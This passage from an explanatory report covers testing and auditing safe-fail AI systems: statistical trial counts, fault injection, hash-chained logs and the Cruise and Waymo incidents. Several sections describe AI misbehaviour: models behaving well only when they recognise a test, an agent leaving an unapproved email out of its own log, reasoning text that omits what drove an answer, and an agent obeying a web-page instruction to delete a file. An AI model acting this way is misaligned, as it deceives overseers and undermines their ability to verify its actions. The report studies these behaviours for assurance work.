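for 95% confidence that the rate is below p. In their main example, p is the human death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles and ε is a hundred times lower.

| Prior confidence that the goal is met | Miles needed without a death |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | 0 |

Zhao and colleagues give the 10% and 90% figures, and the other two follow from the formula. An assessor who thinks there is a 50% chance that the car meets the goal needs almost exactly RAND's mileage. One who is already 95% sure needs no test driving, because a car that meets the goal also meets the much looser claim. Most of the reduction in mileage comes from the prior, so a certifier should examine how the developer arrived at it. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it on simple safety subsystems, such as one that brings the car to a safe stop,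 because engineers can verify those by conventional methods.

Under this method, no amount of failure-free driving can support a claim that the system is safer than the engineering goal, because the assessor has given no reason to believe that it is. Failures also greatly increase the driving required. After 43 deaths, an assessor with 90% prior confidence would need 79 billion miles to support a death rate 20% below that of human drivers, compared with 5 billion by RAND's method.

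### Provoking errors instead of waiting for them

All these calculations concern how rarely a system fails, so the tester has to wait for failures that may never come. A safe-fail claim is about what happens after an error, so a tester can check it by causing errors on purpose.

If a hospital wants to show directly that a system does harm in fewer than 1 in 100,000 decisions, it needs 299,572 trials without harm. It can instead test how often the main system makes errors and how often those errors are missed. If the main system makes no errors in 2,995 ordinary trials, that supports an error rate below 1 in 1,000. If testers then inject 299 errors and the system catches every one and reaches its safe state, that supports a miss rate below 1%. Multiplying the two limits gives 1 in 100,000, after a total of 3,294 trials.

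The saving is smaller for a system that errs more often. A classifier that is wrong on 5% of scans would need a miss rate below 1 in 5,000, so the test would need about 15,000 injected errors. The test covers only harm that begins with an error. Harm from false alarms, the last term in the earlier risk formula, requires a separate test on ordinary inputs.

The argument depends heavily on the injected errors resembling real ones. The system may catch all 299 if they are all blurred scans, but if 30% of its errors in use involve rare tumours that the monitor cannot recognise, the true miss rate is at least 30%. The injected errors must also be independent trials. Three hundred camera frames from one drive in the rain may amount to little more than one test. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) accounts for this by allowing a run's probability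 of failing to differ when the previous run failed.

Detection and fallback may also fail together. Developers often test them separately, and if the monitor misses 1% of errors and the fallback fails in 1% of handovers, developers might conclude that about 2% of errors cause harm. But if most real errors happen in heavy rain, when the fallback's camera is also nearly blind, the fallback could fail in a large share of real handovers. Littlewood and Strigini describe the same effect in programs that separate teams write for the same task. Some inputs are harder than others, so when one program fails, the other is more likely to fail too.

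Testers can avoid part of this problem by treating the system as one chain that starts with an error and ends with the final state of the car or patient. Where a developer relies on two separate channels, Burns and Littlewood's *Reasoning about the Reliability of Multi-Version, Diverse Real-Time Systems* proposes a form of reasoning that does not require an estimate of how strongly the channels' failures are correlated.

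Confidence also falls when testers combine results. In the hospital example, each of the two limits has up to a 5% chance of being wrong, so the tester can guarantee only 90% confidence in the product of the two. To restore 95%, the tester needs 97.5% confidence in each limit, which takes 3,688 ordinary trials and 368 injected errors. The total of 4,056 is still about a seventieth of the number needed for the direct test. With five limits at 95% each, the guaranteed confidence would be only 75%.

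### Fault injection and boundary tests

The basic method is fault injection, in which testers cause a fault and record whether the monitor detected it, how long the system took to reach a safe state, and whether that state was the one the developer had promised. For the insulin pump with the invented specification, they could freeze the glucose reading and check that the pump halts within five minutes and sounds its alarm. For the agent changing a flight, they could cut the connection after it has cancelled the old ticket and check whether the user ends up with a new ticket or a refund.

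If a system has a learned component, the faults used to test it have to include wrong answers. For example, a tester can intercept the model's output of "tumour" and replace it with "healthy, 97%". This tests everything downstream well, but it is a poor test of a monitor that reads the model's internal features, because those features still reflect the correct answer. Real mistakes that developers have collected from test data are better for testing such monitors.

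Small samples are a common weakness in these tests. Yang and Wang's pedestrian monitor missed 2 of 31 silent failures, but at 95% confidence its true miss rate could be as high as 19%, even if those 31 failures were representative.

Scenario tests put the whole system into situations that engineers choose as typical or difficult, such as a child running out from behind a bus. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) cites a call for firmer statistics on when to stop such testing, how much risk remains, and how faithful the simulation is. If a car passes 500 scenarios, engineers can't conclude anything definite about its failure rate unless they know how those scenarios relate to ordinary driving.

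Within a scenario, the most useful tests are near a limit. If a car needs about 30 metres to stop, it will pass almost every test with a wall 60 metres away. Testers learn more by delaying the monitor by a tenth of a second, wetting the road, or placing the wall where the monitor has to act within the next few metres. They should also test the edge of the operating domain. If a car may drive only when visibility exceeds 150 metres, testers should try 160 and 140 metres, and watch what the car does when fog thickens during a trip.

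### Searching for rare failures

Engineers cannot always guess which combinations are dangerous. DNV, a Norwegian company that certifies ships and industrial equipment, presents a three-step workflow for finding them in simulation, called "find, target, certify", in *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI*. The mathematics comes from *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues, 2026).

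The main example is a car following another car that brakes suddenly. Engineers calculate which combinations of speed and distance should be safe, using a simple model in which the following car brakes hard, at 8 metres per second squared. In the simulation, the following car can brake at only 3 metres per second squared, so some of the supposedly safe combinations end in a collision.

1. **Find.** A statistical model learns from each simulated run where the border between safe and unsafe combinations seems to lie. It mostly chooses the next run near that border, where the outcome is least certain, and now and then picks one at random in case there is another dangerous region elsewhere.
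2. **Target.** The tester draws a share α of the runs from the risky region and the rest from ordinary driving. The second group is a precaution in case the search has missed something.
3. **Certify.** The tester gives each collision a weight, equal to how likely that run was under ordinary driving divided by how likely it was in the test. The average of these weights over all runs estimates the ordinary collision rate.

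Suppose one ordinary run in 1,000 ends in a collision, and all the collisions lie in a region that makes up 1% of ordinary driving. A tester who makes 10,000 ordinary runs can expect ten collisions. If half the runs come from the risky region and the other half from ordinary driving, the tester can expect about 505, each given a weight of 0.0198 to correct for the oversampling. The estimated collision rate is still one in 1,000 (505 × 0.0198 ÷ 10,000), but it is based on about fifty times as many collisions.

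The certified upper limit at 95% confidence is

ε = Z + √(2V·ln(40) ÷ N) + 7·ln(40)·W ÷ (3(N − 1)),

where N is the number of runs, Z the weighted average, V the variance of the weighted results, and W the largest possible weight, 1 ÷ (1 − α). In the example, 10,000 targeted runs give a limit of about 0.28%, while the standard calculation for ten collisions in 10,000 ordinary runs gives 0.17%. With a million runs the order reverses, and the limits are about 0.103% and 0.105%. Dietrich and colleagues likewise found that their limit approached the true collision rate faster than the standard one as the number of runs grew. They obtained tighter results on a simulated drone as well.

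The last term in the formula is always larger than 8.6 ÷ N, so certifying a failure rate of one in a billion would take more than eight billion simulated runs. The workflow is therefore more useful for finding failures and measuring moderately rare ones than for proving that a catastrophe is almost impossible. DNV says that the guarantee depends on the simulator resembling the real system and on the tester understanding ordinary operation correctly. In the car example, Dietrich and colleagues assumed that every combination in the candidate set was equally likely, which would not be true in real traffic.

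### Drills and shadow operation

A fallback that works once may not work when many cases arrive together. In a drill, testers send the fallback realistic work at the highest rate it might face and measure the slowest responses as well as the average. Suppose ten remote assistants each need 30 seconds to help a car. If a power cut knocks out the traffic lights and 100 cars need help at once, the last car waits five minutes, a delay that an average from a quiet week would not show.

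The people in a drill should not know which cases are tests. Airports insert images of fictional weapons into the X-rays that screeners check, and a hospital could mix scans with known errors into the referrals that its doctors check. Fallbacks without people need drills too. A company that relies on backups should delete a copy of its database and time how long it takes to restore, using only the access and instructions its staff would have in an emergency.

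In shadow operation, the new system receives live inputs and records what it would have done, while a person or the old system stays in control. This is the closest a tester can get to real use without exposing anyone to the new system's decisions. The main difficulty is deciding afterwards which decision was right when the new system's differs from the one actually made.

Salako and Muhammad explain how to test a monitor that can either allow a car's planned movement or intervene. If the car follows its plan without interference, later sensor data show whether the plan was safe. If the monitor makes the car brake, a safe outcome does not prove that braking was necessary, so analysts have to reconstruct what would have happened otherwise and guess how other drivers would have reacted. In shadow mode, the monitor's interventions do not affect the car, so analysts can avoid some of this reconstruction.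 However, the person driving may have chosen a different path from the one the monitor was judging, and the test does not show how the new system handles the consequences of its own actions.

The records need to distinguish missed dangers from false alarms. In an invented log by Salako and Muhammad, a monitor makes 50,000 decisions under one set of conditions, raising two false alarms and missing two dangers. If the log showed only "four failures", there could have been four missed dangers or none. They found that assessors can still reach dangerously optimistic conclusions from such coarse data, even when they try to use it cautiously.

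Even with a detailed log, a monitor's miss rate has to be calculated over the decisions that involved a real danger. If the monitor misses two in 50,000 decisions, but only 200 of those decisions involved a real danger, its miss rate is 1%, not 0.004%. At 95% confidence, the true rate could be as high as about 3%. Because real dangers are rare, shadow operation accumulates evidence about them slowly, and fault injection has to supply the rest.

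### A statistical certificate for neural networks

Regulators often require AI systems to be robust without saying how robust. Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, propose a certificate to fill this gap. A public authority first sets an acceptable failure probability, δ, and the range of disturbances the system must tolerate, such as a certain amount of glare or camera noise. The developer must then show that the failure rate within that range does not exceed δ.

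The test uses two existing tools, RoMA (Robustness Measurement and Assessment) and gRoMA. RoMA tests one input at a time. It creates many randomly altered copies of an image, such as one of a pedestrian, and records the highest confidence the network gives to any wrong label for each copy. It then checks whether these scores follow a normal distribution, transforming them if necessary, and uses the fitted curve to calculate how likely the network's confidence in a wrong label is to exceed a set threshold. gRoMA repeats this for a random sample of images in one category, averages the results and adds a margin for sampling error. Neither tool needs access to the network's weights.

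In an earlier comparison on networks of about 300 neurons, small enough for an exact calculation, RoMA's estimates were within one percentage point of the true values. RoMA took under 16 minutes, while the exact method took hours. An error of one percentage point is acceptable for many purposes, but it is ten million times larger than the one-in-a-billion figure that Levy and Perl use in their example of an automatic emergency brake. They present that example as a proof of concept and report no measured failure rate for it.

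The sampling margin alone rules the example out. By Hoeffding's inequality, the formula gRoMA uses, the number of images needed for a margin m at 99% confidence is

n = ln(100) ÷ (2m²).

A margin of error of 1% requires about 23,000 images. A margin of one in a billion requires more than 2 × 10¹⁸, and a computer running at a million images per second would need about 73,000 years to process them. The units also differ, since the target is a rate per hour of driving and the tools estimate a probability per disturbed image.

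gRoMA samples only images that the network already classifies correctly, so its certificate estimates how often a disturbance makes a correct answer wrong. A network that misclassifies 5% of undisturbed images could still get an excellent result. Levy and Perl state that the certificate does not cover out-of-distribution inputs, explanations of the system's decisions, fairness or deliberate attacks. It also loses its formal guarantee when the scores do not follow a normal distribution, which often happens when testers add typing errors to a language model's input.

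The method could be practical and easy for an outsider to repeat when the claim is modest, for example that ordinary glare changes fewer than 2% of correct pedestrian detections. Levy and Perl suggest pairing the certificate with a monitor that triggers a fallback when conditions leave the certified range. The certificate would bound errors inside the range, and injection tests would have to show that the monitor and fallback work outside it.

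### Updates

Developers change learned systems often, and each change casts doubt on the old evidence. Littlewood and Strigini warned that there is no limit to how much a bad repair can reduce reliability. Zhao and colleagues calculated how much more driving a car needs after a change. Suppose a car has driven the 69 million miles without a death needed to support its safety claim, and the developer then installs a new version. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, the car needs no further driving. If the assessor is 99% certain, the car needs about 19 million more miles, and at 80% it needs about 170 million more.

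The last figure is larger than the original 69 million because the assessor starts with a weaker belief about the second version. The assessor had 90% confidence that the first version met the engineering goal, but believes only that the second is probably no worse than the first.

This objection is very serious for evidence from mileage, but much less serious for evidence from injected errors. At 30 seconds each, 299 simulated injections take two and a half hours, so a developer can repeat them after every update. Levy and Perl likewise expect developers to repeat their test whenever a system changes materially.

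A retrained model may make new kinds of mistakes, so developers should add errors from the new version to the test set before repeating the test. They should also retest any monitor that relies on the model's internal features. If a supplier can change the model without notice, the operator needs either a way to detect the change, so that it knows when to retest, or a way to stay on the tested version.

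### Systems that recognise a test

The trial-count formula assumes that a system behaves the same way in a test as in use. Recent language models may recognise a test and behave differently in it. This concern applies to models such as GPT-6.2 Astra, described in OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). If a model is careful only when it suspects a test, 299 or even 299,000 clean trials are no evidence of how it will behave with customers.

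OpenAI drew a similar conclusion about an earlier model. In a September revision of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company wrote that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings" and that readers should consider it alongside the findings on evaluation awareness.

Some safe-fail tests avoid the problem because they do not depend on the model's choices. For example, testers can send a harmful command through the agent's account themselves. This tests the access rights, the spending limit and the backup rather than the model.

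Some safeguards depend on the model's behaviour, such as an agent's willingness to stop and ask for help. Testers need to check these under conditions that the model cannot easily tell from real work. They can run the model in shadow mode on live requests or replay past ones. OpenAI used internal traffic from Codex, its coding agent, to simulate deployment and forecast misaligned behaviour. In a replay, testers still have to simulate a response whenever the new model does something the old one did not, and an implausible response could reveal the test.

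## What makes a system auditable, and how to test it

Testers will miss some errors before deployment, so someone will eventually have to work out what a system did when something went wrong. A system is auditable if an outsider can establish from the records what it did, on what inputs and under whose authority. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) sets a similar principle for software agents: authorised parties must be able to reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions during and after a task.

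Whether the records are good enough depends on the question the auditor has to answer. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, borrows a rule from professional auditors, who check that the evidence they need exists before they accept a job. A firm that makes a claim about its agent should state in advance which policy applies, which actions and dates the claim covers, which records would settle it and who writes them, and how an auditor should decide. "Our agent is safe" specifies none of these. "A person approved every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm in March" is much closer to being auditable, and becomes so once the firm says what counts as approval and where to find it.

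### Logging, transparency, explainability and monitoring

Auditors rely on logs, but logs often record too little. Suppose a hospital stores every diagnosis from its scan classifier, but deletes the scans after a week and doesn't record which version of the model was running. If a patient learns a year later that the classifier missed a tumour, nobody can find out why, or which other patients the same fault affected.

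Transparency is about how a system works in general. A bank could publish its lending policy and use a model whose weights anyone can download, yet have no record of the figures the model received when it refused a particular loan. Explainability does not make up for the missing record. The bank might tell the applicant that a short credit history was the main reason, but if it has not kept the application, no one can check whether the model was given the right person's history.

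Live monitoring helps people respond to an incident as it happens, but it doesn't by itself leave a record for investigators. If a remote assistant watches a car's cameras and reacts correctly but nobody saves the video, an investigator has to rely on the assistant's memory.

### The Cruise collision

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian on a crossing in San Francisco. The impact threw her into the next lane, in front of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM). Cruise (2024) later published two investigations it had commissioned, one by the law firm Quinn Emanuel into the company's dealings with regulators and one by the engineering consultancy Exponent into the car.

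Exponent could time many of the events to a hundredth of a second. The car hit the pedestrian at 18.6 mph. To work out which side of the car had been hit, its software looked up where nearby objects had been just before the impact. The laser sensors it relied on for this could detect only the pedestrian's raised leg, which was bent towards the next lane, so the software classified the impact as a side collision.

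The car was programmed to make an emergency stop after a frontal collision, but to pull over to the outermost lane after a side collision. It was already in that lane, but a map error mislabelled the lane's edge, so the software did not accept it as a place to stop. The car stood still for less than a tenth of a second, then drove on, dragging the pedestrian about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. It stopped because her body was slowing one wheel and the software treated the mismatch in wheel speeds as a malfunction. Otherwise it might have continued for up to 100 feet. Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the incident, so a log of malfunctions would have been little use.

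By the time Cruise met regulators the next day, more than 100 of its employees had been told about the dragging. The company planned to show a 45-second video and answer questions. At the meeting with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator of vehicle safety, the video kept freezing. At least two people recalled that the presenter paused it at the impact to take questions and never resumed. Nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging. Cruise sent NHTSA the full video that afternoon, but left the dragging out of the written report it submitted that day. Its ten-day report said there was nothing to add.

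California's Department of Motor Vehicles says the video it saw ended when the car first stopped. The department received a full copy on 13 October, eleven days after the collision, and suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October.

NHTSA discovered the omission by watching the video, and Cruise agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty. Claims Journal (2024) reported that the company would also pay California's utilities commission $112,500, the maximum penalty, for withholding information for 15 days. The U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, announced in *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* that Cruise had admitted a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to influence its investigation, and had agreed to a $500,000 fine.

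Quinn Emanuel had earlier concluded that the evidence did not establish an intention to mislead. Smith (2024) pointed out that the firm's clients included Cruise and GM, and that its report quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length but contains nothing about GM's. The firm also did not interview the regulators. A company-commissioned investigation can uncover a great deal, as this one did, but regulators still need their own access to the evidence.

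The car's records showed what the car had done, but it was harder to establish what people had done, even after Quinn Emanuel had collected more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 people. A forensic search of the presenter's computer did not reveal which video the DMV had seen. More than 100 employees opened the database containing photographs of the scene, but its log does not show who looked at which photograph. Two remote assistants later said they had seen the car move after the impact, and one had also heard the bumps, but Cruise did not interview its assistants until more than a week afterwards.

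Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, reconstructed the collision second by second from the published reports alone, which shows how much an outsider can learn from detailed records. Exponent concluded that the car might have been unable to avoid the pedestrian even if it had reacted to the Nissan hitting her. But Koopman found in the same analysis that braking as soon as she landed in the car's lane would have avoided contact. This difference is hard for an outsider to resolve because Cruise blacked out parts of the analysis as confidential.

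### Completeness requires a second record

A record is complete if it covers every relevant action. An agent that writes its own log cannot demonstrate that the log is complete, as Zhao proves formally. If an agent sends two approved emails and logs both, the log is identical to the one it would produce if it also sent a third email without approval and left it out. An auditor who reads only the log can therefore never conclude that every email had approval.

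The remedy is a second record that the agent does not control. A firm could route all its email through a gateway run by another team, and auditors could then check the gateway's list and the agent's log for emails that appear in only one of them. In one of Zhao's examples, the agent's log passes every check for tampering and contains three emails, while the gateway lists four. The agent may have sent the fourth, or a person may have used the same account. The correct verdict on that email is "undecidable", and the auditor should name the record that would have shown who sent it.

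One proven unauthorised email would refute the firm's claim, but supporting the claim requires records that would have exposed any such email.

Zhao cites an experiment by Dai and colleagues in which the log that an agent's software kept about itself contained 28 planted omissions and fabrications. A tamper check on that log flagged none of them, while a log kept outside the software revealed all 28.

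### How a hash-chained log works

Integrity means that nobody can change a record unnoticed. The usual technique uses a hash function, which turns any text into a short fingerprint. Changing one character gives a completely different fingerprint. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a system for controlling what agents may do, chains its log entries roughly as follows.

1. The recorder writes the first entry in a fixed format, with a sequence number, and computes its fingerprint.
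2. It writes the second entry, adds the fingerprint of the first, and computes a new fingerprint from both.
3. It continues in this way, so that each fingerprint depends on everything before it.
4. To check the log, an auditor recomputes every fingerprint from the beginning. If someone has altered entry 57, its fingerprint no longer matches the copy stored in entry 58.
5. At regular intervals the operator sends the latest fingerprint and the number of entries to an outside party.

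The last step is easy to neglect. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a screening system for genetic design, explains that someone with full control of a log can rewrite it from any point and recompute all the later fingerprints. They can also cut off the end, because what remains is still a valid chain. An auditor can detect either change only by checking the log against a fingerprint and an entry count stored elsewhere.

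Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, tested this by tampering with a synthetic log of 10,000 events at ten positions. They also tried sealing each batch of 100 events with a combined fingerprint and publishing the fingerprints on a blockchain.

| Tampering | Plain log | Hash chain | Chain with sealed batches | Fingerprints also published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
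| Editing or deleting an entry | 0% detected | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Swapping the order of entries | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Keeping two versions of the log for different readers | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The simple chain did not detect changes to the last entry, because no later entry held its fingerprint. The full system added about 48 microseconds per event. At the assumed fees, publishing the fingerprints would cost about $2.30 per 100,000 events on a cheap network, or $6,885 on the main Ethereum network. If the parties can agree beforehand on someone to hold the fingerprints, a timestamping service may be simpler and cheaper.

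None of this protects against false entries. If an attacker takes over the computer that runs the agent, the chain preserves what the recorder wrote before then, but the attacker can add anything afterwards. Bindschaedler and colleagues also say that their system does not guarantee completeness, because an action that bypasses the recorder leaves no entry.

### Versions, people and replay

An auditor needs to link each action to the software version that produced it and the person who authorised it. For a learned system, the version includes the model's weights, its instructions, its tools and any other data that affect its behaviour. For the Cruise car, it would include the map with the mislabelled lane edge.

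A logged approval does not always show that an action was authorised. In another of Zhao's examples, an agent emails a document to a press address after a user clicks "confirm" in its chat window, and it logs the click. The firm's policy requires permission from a separate server, naming the recipient and the document. That server has no such permission, so the email violates the policy. The click shows only that the interface registered a confirmation under someone's account. Even permission from the server would not show that the person understood what they were approving.

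Reproducibility means that an auditor can run the same inputs through the same version and get the same result. This is fairly easy for a frozen scan classifier, provided the hospital has kept the scan. It is harder for language models, which usually choose each word partly at random. To reproduce an output, the auditor needs the model's weights, the exact input including any documents the model retrieved, the sampling settings, and the seed, which is the number that determines the random choices. Even then the result may differ, because different hardware can round numbers differently, and a tiny rounding difference can change a word and everything after it.

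If another company hosts the model, the customer may be unable to control the seed or the hardware, and the company may have withdrawn that version of the model. The customer can still save the model's responses and later replay them through the rest of the system. This shows whether the surrounding software would again allow the deletion or send the email, but not why the model proposed it.

An auditor who still has access to the model can run the case many times and count how often the action recurs. If the model takes the action in 2% of runs, there is an 82% chance that it won't appear in ten runs, and the auditor needs 149 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Failing to reproduce an incident in a few attempts is therefore weak evidence that it did not happen as recorded. A customer who expects to need such tests should require the supplier by contract to keep old versions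 available.

### Access, speed and retention

Records are of little use to an outsider who can't get them in time. The full video of the Cruise collision was ready at 2:14 the next morning, but the company's system did not notify staff until 6:28, after all the car's other data had been uploaded. In the meantime, one employee had to infer from remote-assistance data that the car had moved with the pedestrian underneath.

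How long to keep records depends on how long harm takes to appear. People usually notice a collision at once, but a missed tumour may go unnoticed for years. Records can also disappear by accident. If a firm loses an hour of permission logs while moving to new storage, an auditor cannot tell whether an email sent in that hour was authorised. Zhao recommends reporting the loss as a record-keeping failure, not as proof of a violation.

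Aviation solved much of the access problem by taking control of the evidence away from the operator. An airliner carries two crash-protected recorders, one with at least the last 25 hours of flight data and one that records sound in the cockpit. After a serious accident, government investigators take the recorders and read them themselves, so the airline can't choose which parts they see.

Road vehicles have two narrower recording devices. An event data recorder saves a few seconds of data, such as speed and braking, around a crash. A Data Storage System for Automated Driving (DSSAD) mainly helps establish whether a person or the system was driving. Under an earlier UN regulation on automated lane keeping, it logs events such as switching the system on or off, requests for the driver to take over, and the start of a minimal risk manoeuvre. A similar log from the Cruise car would have shown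 that the car began to pull over after the impact, but not that someone was underneath it.

According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS informal group status report to GRVA* (2026), the responsible working group accepted proposals to amend the 2026 UN driving rules to add DSSAD requirements, and submitted drafts to the UN forum for vehicle regulations. Whether a DSSAD will be useful for more than assigning responsibility will depend on how much of the car's sensor data and decisions it must store.

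Outsiders also need access to totals, such as how often cars need remote help. Senator Markey's office questioned seven companies in February 2026 (Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox), and none would disclose that figure. Aurora and Tesla also gave no figures for communication delays. Waymo reported average one-way delays of 250 milliseconds for assistants overseas and 150 for those in the United States.

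How often a self-driving car requests human help matters when interpreting its safety record. A car that requests help every ten miles could have the same number of collisions as one that does so every 10,000 miles, but it depends much more on the people helping it. Companies can easily count these requests, since each one passes through their systems, and the count would reveal little about how the cars work.

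### Written reasoning as a record

Many language models write out their reasoning before they act, but this text may not be an accurate record of why they acted. The *Singapore Consensus* asks developers to log it, including rejected plans and the influence of retrieved information. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave it out of their recorder and store only the action the model proposed. They argue that reasoning varies between models and versions, that it may contain private or proprietary material, and that suppliers' contracts may forbid customers to log it.

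More basically, the written reasoning may leave out what determined the answer. Researchers at Anthropic tested this in 2025 by adding hints to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the model's reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it about 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 about 39%. Newer models may do better or worse, but an auditor cannot assume that a plausible explanation is complete.

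An agent's written explanation is still worth keeping where contracts allow, because it can suggest what to investigate. Suppose an agent deletes a file after writing that it found an instruction to do so on a web page. The auditor can rerun the case with and without the page, which gives much stronger evidence than the explanation does. If the agent deletes the file in 90 of 100 runs with the page and 2 of 100 without it, the page very probably influenced the deletion.

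### Article 12 of the EU AI Act

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness, to be capable of logging events automatically throughout their lifetime.

The EU has postponed this requirement along with the other high-risk obligations. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the new date is 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include hiring and credit. For AI in products covered by the safety laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices, it is 2 August 2028. The Annex III date had been 2 August 2026. An Annex III system already on the market by the new date has to comply only if someone substantially modifies it later, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A private employer could therefore buy a hiring system in November 2027 and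 use it for years without this requirement applying.

Zhao notes that Article 12 also does not specify which records would settle a particular claim, or who should write them. Technical standards may add detail, but in September 2026 the international standard on AI logging was still a final draft and its European counterpart was awaiting approval. Without a requirement for a second record, a company could install a log that works perfectly and still be unable to show that it is complete.

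### Privacy, trade secrets and cost

The records that make a system auditable can expose the people in them. A robotaxi films passers-by, and an office agent reads private emails. Encryption can reduce this conflict between auditing and privacy. In *aiAuthZ*, the contents of the records are stored encrypted, and the chain covers fingerprints of those contents. The operator can erase old contents and still verify the chain, so the fact and outcome of each decision remain on record.

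Bindschaedler and colleagues give every event its own key. An auditor investigating three events out of a thousand receives three keys and cannot read the rest. However, anyone who obtains the key for a whole batch, for example through a court order, can read every event in it. Bindschaedler and colleagues also caution that destroying keys may not count as erasure under European privacy law. Once an event's contents are erased, the auditor can no longer replay the case.

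Trade secrets are a better reason to limit what is published than to limit what auditors can see. Cruise had reason to hide details of its software from competitors, but a regulator or an auditor bound to secrecy could read the full analysis and publish only the conclusions.

The amount of storage needed depends mainly on what the system records. At 512 bytes per event, the size in Bindschaedler and colleagues' tests, 100,000 agent actions take up about 51 megabytes. Video takes up much more. A car with nine cameras that each produce 5 megabits per second generates about 20 gigabytes an hour, so 1,000 such cars driving 15 hours a day generate about 300 terabytes daily.

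Operators can save money by keeping full video only around notable events, but this relies on the car's software to detect them. The Cruise car detected a collision, so the company's system gave that video priority. If a car hit someone without detecting the collision, the evidence might be overwritten. Operators should also keep a random sample of ordinary driving, and hold all video long enough for an injured person or a witness to report an incident.

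### Testing auditability

A certifier can turn each property into a test with a clear result. The numbers below are examples, and the certifier would set the actual values according to the possible harm.

| Property | Test | Pass if |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Compare a month of the system's log with a separate record, in both directions | Every action appears in both |
| Integrity | Let testers with administrator rights edit, reorder, cut short and rewrite a copy of the log | The auditor detects every change to entries already covered by an outside fingerprint |
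| Attribution | Pick 60 actions at random | Each leads to one exact software version and to a person whose permission covered it |
| Reproducibility | Feed saved model outputs through the rest of the system | It takes the same actions every time |
| Outside access | Have an auditor request records without help from the development team | The auditor receives readable originals |
| Timeliness | Trigger an unannounced incident at night | The full record is available within an hour |
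| Retention | Request the oldest records that the operator should still have | They open and pass the integrity test |

A system could pass all seven tests and still leave an investigator unable to reconstruct an incident, for example if the clocks used for two logs are out of sync. The main test should therefore be a drill in which outsiders reconstruct an incident from start to finish.

One outside team causes a set of incidents in a realistic copy of the system and keeps a sealed account of each. A second team receives only the records and must state what the system did, on what inputs, with which version and under whose authority. The first team should also damage some of the records, for instance by deleting a field or by removing an entry and recomputing the chain. The right answer may then be "undecidable", and a confident account would be a serious error. Zhao proposes a similar test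 with planted violations and damaged records, but has not yet run it.

The main parts of the score are the share of incidents that the second team reconstructs correctly and the time it takes. By the rule for clean trials in the previous section, the team would have to reconstruct all 59 of 59 incidents correctly to support a claim, with 95% confidence, that outsiders can reconstruct at least 95% of such incidents. If it reconstructed 56, the result would support a claim of only about 87%. The scorers should count wrong reconstructions separately from incomplete ones, because a wrong account can lead developers to repair the wrong part or blame the wrong person. They should also report the slowest time, because a two-hour average doesn't help if the one incident that calls for grounding the fleet takes two weeks.

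The format of the records can greatly affect how long an investigation takes. In one of the incidents that Bindschaedler and colleagues planted, a text search for safety checks in an ordinary log returned 79 entries, only one of which was relevant. A search by labelled field returned only the relevant entry. However, they designed both the incidents and the searches, and a mature logging product would probably do better than their plain log.

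As with injected errors, the result applies only to incidents like those in the drill. Designers who think mainly about the machine might leave out questions about what staff knew and told regulators, which were the hardest to answer after the Cruise collision. A good drill would include a few of these, such as which version of a video the company showed at a meeting.

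## Why a safe fallback can stop being safe as deployment grows

Copies of a deployed system usually share one fallback, such as a team of remote assistants or a group of doctors, and that fallback can fail when too many copies need it at once. This happened to Waymo, the leading US robotaxi operator, in San Francisco in December 2025.

### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of the city, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Its *Autonomously navigating the real world*, published three days later, explains that a car sometimes asks a remote assistant to confirm that it can go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but requests for confirmation piled up, and some cars stood in the road waiting for an answer.

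According to Waymo's filing to California's utilities commission (Waymo, 2026), the first signals failed at about noon, and the cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 3 pm, Waymo began recalling cars to their depots because some of its own buildings had lost power. Requests rose far above their usual volume at about 5 pm, and Waymo suspended the service at 5:55. The Voice of San Francisco reported from a city hearing in March 2026 that Waymo at first let trips in progress continue so that passengers could reach their destinations.

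*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) gives the city's account, including that of the police, fire and emergency management departments. City staff found 42 reported incidents involving automated vehicles between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Incidents peaked from 6 to 8 pm, after Waymo had suspended the service. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, for a total of 2 hours and 36 minutes, most of it on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. The mayor eventually contacted the company himself.

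The fire department recorded three cases in which Waymo cars got in its way. The first firefighters reached the burning substation at 2:20 pm and had to move a car so other units could get in. Shortly after 5:14 pm, a disabled car stopped an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late. Another car blocked a unit on its way to a fire near Grant Avenue. The city had told robotaxi companies to avoid that area, but 21 minutes later a dispatcher was still on hold trying to get the car removed.

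SFMTA cautions that these records are incomplete because staff had more urgent work than documenting robotaxis. It also says that the effects of the cars are hard to separate from those of the blackout.

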